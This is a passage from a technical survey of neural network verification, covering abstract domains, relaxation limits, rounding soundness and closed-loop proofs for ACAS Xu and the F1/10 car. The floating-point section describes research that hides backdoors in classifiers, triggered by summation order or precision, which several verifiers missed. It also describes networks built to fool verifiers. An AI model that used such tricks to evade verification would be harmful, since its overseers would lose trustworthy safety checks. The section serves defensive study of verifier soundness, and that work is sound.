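The grouping works poorly for dense network layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, so any grouping separates units that the next layer combines. If h₁ and h₂ both equal some x in [−1, 1] but belong to different groups, the analysis bounds h₁ − h₂ by [−2, 2], although the difference is always 0.

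Using one large octagon, despite the extra computation, would help only a little, because octagons can't express a relation such as h = 0.31x₁ + 0.99x₂. Polyhedra can, but some of their operations require a list of corners. A layer in an ACAS Xu network has 50 units, and a box in 50 dimensions has about 10¹⁵ corners.

Zonotopes and linear bounds avoid this by relating each unit to the network's inputs instead of to its neighbours, and neither method has to list any corners. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so its zonotope needs at most 305 noise terms, and one layer of 50 units needs at most 15,250 coefficients. DeepPoly needs two lines for each ReLU.

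The shared noise terms can also connect separate networks. PyRAT's developers say its zonotopes let it handle the new properties that involve several networks.

These methods do not track the relation between approximation errors. In the zonotope for max(0, x) and max(0, −x), the noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ vary independently, although the value of x determines both. The analysis therefore includes combinations of errors that no input produces, and a layer with many uncertain ReLUs has many such combinations.

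### Sets with no smallest join

Standard loop analysis relies on any two sets in the domain having a smallest set in the domain that contains both. Boxes, octagons and polyhedra have this property, but two zonotopes don't always have a smallest zonotope containing both. The analysis also relies on transformers being monotone, which means that shrinking the input set never adds points to the output set. Several network transformers aren't monotone.

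The line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the point (0, 1) have no smallest join among zonotopes. Any zonotope that contains both also contains the triangle between them. Two such zonotopes are the unit square and the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A smallest join would have to lie inside both of these, but they overlap only in the triangle, which isn't a zonotope because it has no centre of symmetry.

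An analysis with zonotopes must therefore choose among several joins, for example by volume or by the number of noise terms, and the result can depend on the order in which it merges sets. The same example shows that the intersection of two zonotopes may not be a zonotope. Chen and Cousot's decision tree needs intersections because it re-imposes the branch conditions along a path after every join. With zonotopes at the leaves, the analysis has to enlarge the intersection to a zonotope, and some states that belong on one side of a test end up on both.

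Star sets avoid this enlargement because they handle flat branch conditions exactly. Joins remain a problem, so tools based on stars often keep lists of sets instead of joining them.

Monotonicity fails even for a network with a single ReLU. Suppose a network computes

y = max(0, x) − x,

which is never negative. DeepPoly bounds the ReLU from below by αx, with α = 0 or α = 1 according to its smallest-area rule. For an input range [l, u] that includes 0 in its interior, the area is u(u − l)/2 with α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with α = 1. The rule therefore picks α = 1 if the range extends further to the right of 0 than to the left, and α = 0 if it extends further to the left.

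| Input set | Area with α = 0 | Area with α = 1 | Lower line for the ReLU | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1.2] | 1.32 | 1.1 | x | 0 |
| [−1, 0.9] | 0.855 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.9 |

The second input set lies inside the first, yet its bound is much worse. With α = 0, the analysis establishes only that y ≥ −x, which allows y = −0.9 at x = 0.9. Choosing α to minimize the area is reasonable for a ReLU in isolation, but it ignores how the network uses the ReLU's output.

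The zonotope band isn't monotone either, because its slope depends on the input range. At x = 0.9, its lower edge is about 0.49 for the larger set and 0.43 for the smaller one. Intervals and the triangle relaxation are monotone.

As a result, splitting can make a proof fail. If an analysis cuts [−1, 1.2] at 0.9, the right-hand cell gives exactly 0 and the left-hand cell gives −0.9, so the bound for the whole set drops from 0 to −0.9. The analysis can avoid this by keeping the old bound whenever the new one is worse, because a bound that holds for a set also holds for every part of it.

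Another remedy is to choose α for each verification question. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the final bound, and with α = 1 both input sets in the table give 0. The search takes extra time and may stop before it finds the best slope, but every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound.

In a loop, a transformer that isn't monotone can make the computed sets grow and shrink from one iteration to the next instead of converging. The analysis is still sound, because any set that a sound transformer maps into itself is an invariant, however the analysis found it.

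### The limits of refining each step

When Astrée raises a false alarm, its developers can usually find the step that caused it and make the analysis of that step more precise. Mathematicians have proved limits on how much such local improvements can help with neural networks.

For intervals, the limit shows up with only three points. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider networks whose output should be negative near −2, positive near 0 and negative near 2. If the sign selects the mode, the controller uses one mode in the middle and another on both sides. The network

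1 − |x| = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

does this, with mode boundaries at −1 and 1. On the interval [−r, r], the output is positive for every r below 1. Interval analysis bounds each ReLU by r separately, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so it proves this only for r below 0.5.

A different network might do better, but Mirman and colleagues prove that no feedforward ReLU network of any size lets interval analysis establish the correct sign at every radius below 1 around all three points. Such a network would be continuous and change sign at −1 and 1, so its output would be 0 at both. They show that whenever a network gives the same output at two such points, interval analysis also finds that output possible for some interval strictly between them. The analysis can't rule out 0 on that interval, so it can't prove the sign there.

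Because the theorem requires a proof at every radius right up to the boundary, it doesn't rule out a proof up to a radius of, say, 0.9. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) had already shown that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function. Intervals can therefore work if the specification leaves a margin around the mode boundary.

Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. Suppose a network's outputs must alternate between −1 and 1 at the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, and must have the correct sign within a fixed distance α of each point. For any α above 0 and up to 1, interval analysis can't prove this for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine points when α = 0.5. Mirman and colleagues also construct one-hidden-layer networks that classify any finite set of labelled points on a line correctly at every distance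 up to the halfway mark, so networks that meet the requirement exist, but interval analysis can't prove that they meet it.

#### The triangle as a barrier

More precise relaxations are also limited. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) studies methods that replace each nonlinear unit with a convex enclosure. For a ReLU, the tightest such enclosure is the triangle. DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN all use such enclosures, so none of them can be more precise than solving the triangle relaxation exactly, given the same bounds on the ReLUs' inputs.

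Another family of methods leaves the ReLUs as they are and solves the dual problem, which optimises over multipliers. Salman and colleagues prove that these methods face the same limit, with exactly the same best bound. Their theorem applies when the set of inputs is convex and units within a layer don't interact. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units meet the second condition, as does max pooling with windows that don't overlap.

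They then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation of this kind for image classifiers. It improved only slightly on a much faster method. The smallest harmful perturbation that a search could find for an image was typically 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest one that the relaxation could prove harmless. The true threshold lies between the two, so imperfect search may account for part of the gap.

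A choice between two modes by score shows what the triangle misses. A network can compute the larger of two scores as

max(y₁, y₂) = y₂ + max(0, y₁ − y₂).

If both scores are in [0, 1], so is the larger one. The ReLU's input, y₁ − y₂, is in [−1, 1], so the triangle relaxation bounds its output above by (y₁ − y₂ + 1)/2. Adding y₂ gives an upper bound of (y₁ + y₂ + 1)/2 on the larger score, which reaches 1.5 when both scores are 1.

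Rewriting the network doesn't always help. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that more precise relaxations can analyse a wider class of one-variable functions exactly, if the network has a suitable form. With several variables, even the best relaxation of individual ReLUs cannot analyse some convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions exactly, whatever ReLU network computes them. The larger of two scores is a convex, monotone, piecewise linear function.

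#### Ways past the barrier

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduces one way past the barrier, which is to enclose a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. In the example, the ReLU's output is 1 at the corner y₁ = 1, y₂ = 0 of the unit square and 0 at the other three. The tightest concave upper bound over the square is therefore min(y₁, 1 − y₂). Adding y₂ gives min(y₁ + y₂, 1), which never exceeds 1, so the bound is exact. The complete set of such inequalities for one ReLU can grow exponentially with its number of inputs, so a practical algorithm generates only the ones it needs. In experiments on standard image networks, a fast method based on this relaxation outperformed the best possible method that uses only triangles.

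A multi-neuron relaxation encloses several ReLUs jointly. For the vehicle's mode test, g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), the triangles allow both ReLUs to output ½ at x = 0, although both are actually 0. Every true pair of outputs satisfies

max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x,

so the joint enclosure satisfies it too. The analysis then knows that g(x) = x and restricts mode R to x ≥ 0 immediately, whereas separate triangles give only x ≥ −1/3. The difficulty is in choosing which ReLUs to combine. A layer of 50 ReLUs contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and the enclosure of each group becomes more complicated as the group grows. α,β-CROWN instead adds selected inequalities, called cutting planes, that hold for the real network but exclude part of the relaxation.

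Splitting also avoids all of these limits, because the theorems concern a single analysis of an undivided set. Even intervals become accurate on small enough cells. For the network 1 − |x|, one split at 0 is enough, but in general the number of cells or subproblems can be very large.

The remaining option is to change the network. Certified training penalises a network when an analysis can't prove its behaviour, so the network learns weights that are easier to verify. Two classifiers from VNN-COMP's certified-training benchmark show the current price. Both use the image collection CIFAR-10 and the same network design, but they allow different changes to each pixel, given as a fraction of its full range:

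| Allowed change | Correct on unmodified images | Proved correct for every allowed change |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |

According to Mirman and colleagues, ordinary classifiers already exceeded 95% accuracy on unmodified images in 2021. Even for the networks in the table, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.58% of the images with the smaller change, and on 14.33% for a wider network.

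Controllers may lose less, since they usually have far fewer inputs than an image classifier. Training on sets of states made CORA's proof for the obstacle-avoidance controller in ARCH-COMP much faster. But a controller that switches modes abruptly needs its output to change steeply somewhere, and training for verifiability tends to smooth out such changes. Leaving the switch in ordinary code avoids this conflict, because each mode's network can then be smooth.

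### Computing with rounded numbers

All the proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In single precision (32-bit), 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In double precision (64-bit), the same calculation gives 1.

An analyser for control software can account for floating-point rounding because the C code specifies most of the order of operations and the analyser can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Neural network software often leaves the order to a library, which may change it to suit the processor, the available memory or the number of inputs it handles at once.

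An early attack by Zombori and colleagues (2021) used networks that cause numerical errors in the optimisation solvers of some verifiers, so that the verifier declares an unsafe network safe. Another, by Jia and Rinard (2021), used inputs that break a verified property when the deployed network uses a different numerical precision from the verifier.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can correctly bound the exact mathematical network and still be wrong about the network that runs, because rounding makes the running network a different function. This is true even if the verifier uses exact arithmetic.

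They demonstrate this by hiding backdoors in an image classifier. Each backdoor has a detector, a unit that adds fixed numbers, and the rounded sum depends on how the computer does the arithmetic. One detector adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. Adding these from left to right in double precision gives 512. If 2⁵³ comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which triggers the backdoor.

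The classifier labels 98.11% of test images correctly when the backdoor is inactive and 0.11% when it is active. The accuracy of one of the networks rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when it processed ten images at a time instead of one.

Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier configurations on these networks, including versions of DeepZ, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN. All ten missed both the backdoor that responds to a change of precision and the one with the 512 ones. Six missed another backdoor that depends on the order of addition, and none missed the easiest one. The backdoor with the 512 ones never activated in the eight computing environments they tried, so that result shows a gap in the proofs rather than a failure observed in use.

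An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such extreme numbers by accident. But Szász and colleagues also cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025), who changed a network's classification of some inputs just by reordering its operations. In a controller, such a change could select a different mode.

The same ambiguity has arisen in VNN-COMP, whose earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if it violates the property exactly when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. If the network's output is only within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the proof stands. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge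 that the fixed environment also rounds numbers, so its result in the closest cases may not hold on every computer.

#### Making the proof cover the deployed network

The cleanest solution is to fix the order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis is sound for the deployed network if the environment is deterministic and the analysis uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. These conditions are more realistic for a controller that runs on a single processor core than for a large model on a graphics processor. If the order can vary, the analysis must find the orders that give the lowest and highest results, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. Fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a constant number of digits after the point, is another option because its rounding error is easier to bound.

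A cruder method bounds the rounding error for every order of addition at once. When a computer adds n numbers, the error is at most about (n − 1)·u·S, where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the bound is about 4, which covers both possible results, 0 and 1. For a more typical unit, with 50 terms whose absolute values add up to 10, the bound is about 0.00003. A verifier would have to add such an error at every layer and carry it through the rest of the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding for a different kind of certificate, based on how fast a network's output can change.

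#### Why mode boundaries are sensitive

An error of 0.00003 in a steering command barely affects a vehicle. The same error in a mode score can make the controller choose a different mode, and then the command may change completely. If δ bounds the total rounding error in the difference between two scores, a sound analysis must allow mode i wherever

yᵢ(x) − yⱼ(x) ≥ −δ for every other mode j.

This adds a thin band of states along each boundary where more than one mode is possible.

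For the vehicle, mode R becomes possible at every offset of at least −δ. This is harmless with the barrier at |x| < 0.8. With the wider barrier at |x| < 1, which leaves no safety margin, rounding could make the controller choose mode R for a vehicle just left of 0 and steer it to an offset slightly below 1, inside the barrier. Splitting the states more finely would not remove this alarm, since the deployed controller could really cause the collision.

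## Switching written in code: the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks

ACAS Xu switches between neural networks using a few lines of ordinary code. It helps an unmanned aircraft (the ownship) avoid colliding with another aircraft (the intruder). Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (fly straight), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

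In the original design, the advisory comes from lookup tables that hold a score for each advisory in each situation. The tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for existing aircraft computers. Kyle Julian and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to imitate an early version of the tables, which reduced the size to about 3 megabytes.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude. Each network takes as input the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of the five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. If both aircraft fly at the same altitude, τ stays at 0 and the choice of network depends only on the previous advisory, so there are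 five modes.

The code that selects the network is easy to analyse because it only looks up a variable with a few possible values. But that variable is the advisory that a network issued one second earlier, so the analysis still has to determine which advisories each network can issue.

The 186 ACAS Xu problems in VNN-COMP don't test switching between networks. Ladner and colleagues list four properties for all 45 networks and six more for one network each, and every property concerns a single run of one network.

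### Moving a box and listing the next commands

Clavière and colleagues analyse encounters at equal altitude. The plant's state consists of the intruder's position (x, y) as seen from the ownship, its relative heading ψ, and the two constant speeds. If y points forwards and u is the ownship's turn rate to the left in radians per second, the intruder's relative motion is

x′ = −v_int·sin ψ + u·y

y′ = v_int·cos ψ − v_own − u·x

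ψ′ = −u.

The terms u·y and −u·x arise because the axes turn with the ownship. *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Claviere, 2020), a set of slides about the method, omits them from the equations. In a strong turn with the intruder 8,000 feet away, these terms can reach about 420 feet per second, so a proof based on the shorter equations would not apply to real aircraft.

The analysis tracks pairs of a box and a command, called symbolic states. At every control step, it processes each pair as follows:

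1. Validated simulation, a form of numerical integration that bounds its own error, moves the box forward by one second in ten substeps. For each substep, it produces a box that covers the whole tenth of a second. The analysis compares this box with the collision circle, which has a radius of 500 feet around the ownship.
2. The command in force selects the network.
3. Interval arithmetic converts the box from the start of the second into ranges for the network's inputs, and ReluVal computes a range for each of the five scores.
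4. Every advisory whose score could be the lowest becomes a possible next command.
5. Each possible next command forms a new pair with the box from the end of the second.

The analysis stops following a pair once its whole box is out of sensor range. An initial cell counts as safe only if no box touches the collision circle and every pair leaves sensor range within 20 seconds.

Each pair can produce up to five new ones, so the method limits the number of pairs. While there are too many, it finds the two pairs with the same command whose boxes have the closest centres, and replaces them with one pair whose box contains both. It never joins pairs with different commands, because the command determines both how the ownship moves and which network runs next. The limit must therefore be at least five, one pair for each command, and Clavière and colleagues set it to five. Each command then gets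 a single box if all five are possible, but if only two are possible, they can share up to five boxes.

Step 5 pairs each possible next command with the whole box, without removing the states in which the network would choose a different command. Suppose a box contains intruders from 20 feet left to 20 feet right of the ownship's nose, and the network always turns away from the side the intruder is on. The analysis creates one pair for a left turn and one for a right turn, both with the full 40-foot range. It then follows some encounters in which the ownship turns towards the intruder, although the real controller would turn away.

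Instead of filtering, Clavière and colleagues start from very small boxes, which are less likely to contain states with different advisories.

### What twelve days of computing proved

In the experiment, the ownship flies at 700 feet per second, and the intruder flies at 600 feet per second on a constant heading. The ownship is flying straight when the encounter begins, with the intruder coming within 8,000 feet.

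Clavière and colleagues divided the circle of possible starting positions into 629 arcs of 80 feet, and the possible headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians. This gave 198,764 initial cells. When the analysis couldn't prove a cell safe, it halved the cell in x, y and ψ and tried again on the eight smaller cells. It did this at most twice, so one initial cell could become up to 64.

The analysis took about 12 days on a computer with 24 processor cores and proved 90.3% of the initial states safe. Coverage was lowest, at around 75%, for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, and was between 85% and 100% elsewhere. These regions also took far longer to analyze, about 14 hours per 500-foot stretch of the circle, compared with 17 minutes or less for most others.

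The remaining 9.7% could contain real collisions, false alarms, or encounters that were still in progress after 20 seconds. The method doesn't search for actual collisions, so it can't tell these cases apart. The percentage also doesn't measure collision risk, because it counts all cells equally, regardless of how often the encounters they represent occur in real airspace.

At least some of the unproved states are unsafe. For example, an intruder may start 8,000 feet straight ahead and fly directly at the ownship, so that the gap closes at 1,300 feet per second. The ownship flies straight for the first second because a new command takes effect only at the next control step. Even if it then makes and holds the strongest possible turn, the aircraft pass about 485 feet apart, inside the collision circle. No controller limited to these five commands could prevent this, so a proof for every initial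 state was impossible under these assumptions.

Clavière and colleagues suggest using the result in flight. If an encounter began in a cell without a proof, the aircraft could switch to a more robust controller. They also propose retraining the networks on examples from the difficult regions.

### A proof for a simpler system

A year earlier, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved a related system safe. Some of the official systems were still under development and not public, so they built an open-source system, HorizontalCAS, inspired by an early version of ACAS Xu. It has 40 networks, with half as many ReLUs per layer as the ACAS Xu networks. The ownship's speed is fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185.

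The method divides the possible positions and headings into 74.1 million cells, which are smaller near the ownship. Before following any encounters, it uses ReluVal to determine which of the five advisories each network might issue somewhere in each cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours.

The second stage computes the reachable set as a list of cells. It starts 80 seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation, with every cell counted as reachable. For each reachable cell and each advisory possible there, it encloses the positions one second later in a box and marks every cell the box touches as reachable. Like the method of Clavière and colleagues, it applies each possible advisory to the whole cell. At every step, it also adds the cells at the edge of sensor range, since a new intruder could appear there at any time.

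The set stopped changing 115 seconds after τ reached 0, so it is an invariant. It contains no collisions, so the proof holds for unlimited time. The smallest separation it allows is 1,046 feet.

Clavière and colleagues object that this method checks for collisions only once a second. The gap between checks is harmless here because the distance between the aircraft can change by at most 385 feet per second, and no moment is more than half a second from a check. The aircraft therefore never come within about 850 feet of each other.

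The proof depends heavily on its other assumptions:

- **Exact turns.** The ownship turns at exactly the advised rate and the intruder flies straight. With even slight deviations, the method could no longer exclude a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks that issue turns more readily, and proved them safe for deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second.
- **A slower intruder.** The proof failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed. Enlarging each box to whole cells lets the intruder gain a little ground at every step, until it appears to catch the ownship.
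- **Perfect sensors.** With position errors of up to 5%, the ReluVal stage took about a hundred times as long and the proof failed. Many cells then allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn whatever the previous advisory, so the system could keep reversing until a collision.

Distance and angle are the natural inputs for the networks, but they gave bounds on the aircraft's motion that were too loose for the analysis. They therefore retrained the networks to take x and y instead.

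Julian and Kochenderfer found a similar problem with reversals in VerticalCAS, which they also developed. If the pilot could respond up to three seconds late, the aircraft might cross the intruder's altitude while following an outdated advisory, and the network would then reverse its advice. They restored the proof by adding a rule in ordinary code that blocks a second reversal. This required no retraining, but they had to add the number of past reversals to the labels in their analysis.

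### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove the ACAS Xu networks safe for their whole operating range. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200, with any relative heading. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the limit of the networks' training data. The aircraft may be at the same altitude or converging on the same altitude, so the proof must cover all 45 networks. Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, immediate turns at the advised rate and an intruder that flies straight.

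The first step is to change the controller so that it rounds the state before running the network. At the coarsest setting, it rounds positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. All states in the same rounding cell give the network the same input, so running the network once determines the advisory for the whole cell. The boundaries between modes lie exactly along the edges of cells, so filtering by mode needs no approximation.

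The analysis then works backwards:

1. It divides all collision states into 1,267,200 star sets, each with a last command.
2. For each set, it computes where the aircraft were one second earlier. This is exact because their motion is linear in suitable coordinates while the command stays constant.
3. The network that ran at that earlier moment depends on the command before it, so the analysis tries all five possibilities. It runs the matching network on every rounding cell that overlaps the earlier set, and keeps only the parts where the network issues the required command.
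4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing is left, which means that the collision is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which gives a complete path from a valid start to a collision.

Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran simulate it again with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, they use finer rounding and repeat the analysis.

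The first search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but is too slow to get away |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path and turns back into it |
| 964 | 1,198 | The ownship keeps turning right during the final seconds |
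| 111 | 390 | The advice changes abruptly from a weak left to a strong right turn |

The second case is the most worrying because the controller causes the collision. Based on the starting state, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet away if the ownship had flown straight. A system can reduce the total number of collisions, the usual measure in simulation studies, and still create new ones like this.

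In the third case, the ownship flies straight until τ falls from 71 to 70 seconds, when the code selects a different network and the first turn begins. The aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they lose vertical separation, so this barely counts as a collision.

Bak and Tran suspect that the fourth case results from how the controller represents angles. Angles of −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction, but when the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to 180, the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. The advice reverses at that moment. This jump behaves like a switch between modes, although nobody intended it.

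Random testing rarely finds such cases. On average, about 17 of every 1.5 million simulated encounters ended in a collision when the aircraft started at equal altitude, and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. In 150 million runs of each kind, the fastest ownship in any collision flew at 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second.

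Bak and Tran also proved safety when the ownship flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies only to the controller with rounding and does not establish whether the original is safe. They point out that an aircraft could use the rounded controller, which would behave like a large lookup table and might be easier to certify.

The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other can close at 2,400 feet per second, so an intruder could cross the whole 1,000-foot collision circle between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

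### Why the answers differ

The results look contradictory, since one system is safe, another is mostly safe and a third is unsafe. But they concern different encounters:

| | Julian and Kochenderfer | Clavière and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, HorizontalCAS | 5 of the 45 for ACAS Xu | All 45 for ACAS Xu |
| Ownship speed (ft/s) | 200 | 700 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed (ft/s) | 185 | 600 | 0 to 1,200 |
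| Sensor range (ft) | 50,000 | 8,000 | 60,760 |
| New command takes effect | Immediately | After one second | Immediately |
| Collision check | Once a second | At all times | Once a second |
| Finding | Safe for unlimited time | 90.3% of starts proved safe | Real collisions |

Bak and Tran analyzed the ACAS Xu networks at the speeds Julian and Kochenderfer used and proved the rounded controller safe, so the two studies' findings agree where their conditions overlap. The analysis took 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most 2.2 CPU-hours, compared with 227 CPU-hours for HorizontalCAS.

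The collisions that Bak and Tran found don't contradict the proofs of Clavière and colleagues either. None of the four involves speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, and all of them begin much further away. By the time the aircraft are 8,000 feet apart, the ownship may have been turning for half a minute, which puts it in a different mode from the one in which Clavière and colleagues start every encounter, so their proof doesn't cover it. Conversely, the unavoidable head-on collision at 8,000 feet is weak evidence about a controller that can detect the intruder at 60,000 feet.

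Bak and Tran describe the earlier forward analyses as covering only specific scenarios with small sets of initial states. This slightly understates the work of Clavière and colleagues, whose cells together cover every direction of approach, though only for a single pair of speeds. Their cells are already so small that they need 198,764 of them, and covering even ten ranges of each speed would multiply that number by a hundred. At the same rate, the analysis would take more than three years instead of 12 days.

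Julian and Kochenderfer proved VerticalCAS safe, while the ARCH-COMP tools found collisions. Here too, the results come from different problems. The proof assumes an intruder in level flight and a narrow range of accelerations, and it begins 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. ARCH-COMP places the aircraft in chosen starting states, some of which the controller might never let them reach. The networks also differ in size. Those in the competition have 20 ReLUs per layer, according to *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023), and Julian and Kochenderfer's have 25.

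### Later closed-loop results

Several groups have since studied the ACAS Xu loop more narrowly than Bak and Tran did. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues apply star sets to particular encounters. A related benchmark, which Kerianne Hobbs co-wrote, defines ten safety properties for an intruder at the same altitude. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues alternate at each step between the network verifier nnenum and Verse, a tool that follows the aircraft's motion.

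In the broadest comparison, *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques* (2022), Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues tested three tools on 225 problems from ACAS Xu, from a vertical collision avoidance system, and from a cart that balances a pole. At least one tool solved 97.3% of the problems. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 90.3%, because each problem in this study starts from one chosen state with some uncertainty around it.

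In the comparison, the tool NNV spent 95% of its time on the plant's motion and 5% on the networks, so faster network verifiers alone would barely speed it up. On the vertical system, NNV did better than SAMBA, the tool based on the box-and-command method, because NNV's tighter sets led to fewer possible advisories and so fewer paths to follow.

A hybrid zonotope can represent a union of many convex sets, so a single one can hold a network's inputs together with the matching outputs. The analysis can then determine which advisories are possible for a given set of states. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* used this to rule out five of the nine networks over a large part of the state space for VerticalCAS encounters that begin with the clear-of-conflict advisory.

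Two other papers verify different properties of the vertical networks. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) treats the aircraft's accelerations as random and gives guarantees about the probability of a collision. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks each advisory against rules that guarantee safety for unlimited time. It reports an encounter in which a network first tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then to descend at the same rate, which is unsafe.

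## Switching by a learned mode predictor: the F1/10 racing car

ACAS Xu can look up which network to run, because its code stores the previous advisory. A car on an unfamiliar track has to infer its mode from sensor readings, and it may infer the wrong one. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) proved a controller of this kind safe in a simulation of the F1/10 racing car. The proof covers every track built from five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees.

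### The car and its networks

The car's state consists of its position (x, y), its heading θ and its speed v. The throttle is constant, and the controller sets the angle φ of the front wheels ten times a second. The car then moves according to

x′ = v·cos θ

y′ = v·sin θ

θ′ = (v/0.45)·tan φ

v′ = 1.633·(2.4 − v).

The controller receives only a LiDAR scan, not these values. A LiDAR is a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest wall along each of its laser rays. The F1/10 car's sensor has 1,081 rays, but the simulated one has 21 because the computation needed for the proof grows exponentially with the number of rays. The simulated rays are spread from 115 degrees left to 115 degrees right and have a range of 5 metres.

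The controller has one mode for each kind of segment but only two steering networks. One learned 90-degree right turns and also drives the straights, and the other learned 120-degree right turns. For a left turn, the controller mirrors the scan and reverses the steering command. Ivanov and colleagues also tried to train a single network for a whole track, in three sizes, but none completed a lap.

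Six more networks choose the mode. The mode predictor reads a scan and names one of the five modes. Each mode also has an exit detector, which outputs 1 if the scan suggests that the car is no longer in that kind of segment, and 0 otherwise. If o_k is the scan at control step k and μ is the predictor, the mode q_k is

q_k = q_{k−1} if the exit detector for q_{k−1} outputs 0

q_k = μ(o_k) if it outputs 1.

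The controller therefore keeps its mode until the exit detector fires, then uses the predictor to select a new one. The predictor also selects the initial mode.

This division makes training easier, because each exit detector only has to recognise the end of one mode. It also lets the controller recover from mistakes. If the predictor picks the wrong mode, that mode's exit detector should fire at the next step and trigger another prediction. In simulated runs, the predictor sometimes picked the wrong mode far from a turn but corrected itself in time.

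Better training couldn't remove all of these mistakes. The far wall of the 90-degree right turn is 6.5 metres from the entrance, beyond the LiDAR's range, so a car that has just entered the turn gets the same readings as on a straight.

### A chain of proofs

The proof has to distinguish the segment that the car is actually in from the mode that the controller has chosen. Each kind of segment has a pre-region, which contains the states in which a car may enter it, and a post-region, which contains the states in which a car may leave it. Positions are relative to the segment's own entrance. The proof requires four conditions:

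1. Every initial state is in a pre-region.
2. From every state in a segment's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without hitting a wall and without leaving the segment at any other point.
3. Every state in a post-region is at the end of its segment.
4. Every post-region, once converted to the next segment's coordinates, lies inside that segment's pre-region, whichever kind of segment comes next.

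Together these conditions cover any sequence of segments. A car that starts in a segment's pre-region finishes in its post-region, which puts it in the next segment's pre-region, where the same argument applies. There are almost ten million possible tracks with ten segments, but condition 2 takes only five proofs, one for each kind of segment. Condition 4 needs only a simple linear programming check for each of 25 pairs of segments.

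Approximation errors don't build up from one segment to the next, because each proof starts from the whole pre-region, regardless of how the car got there. The conditions also guarantee progress, because a controller that stopped the car in the middle of the track would fail condition 2 even though it would never hit a wall.

#### Why the predictor can be wrong

Condition 2 is about the complete controller, including the predictor, the exit detectors and the steering networks. Ivanov and colleagues check it with Verisig, which turns the networks into hybrid automata. If a set of states allows more than one mode, the analysis follows each mode separately, using the steering network that the controller would use in that mode.

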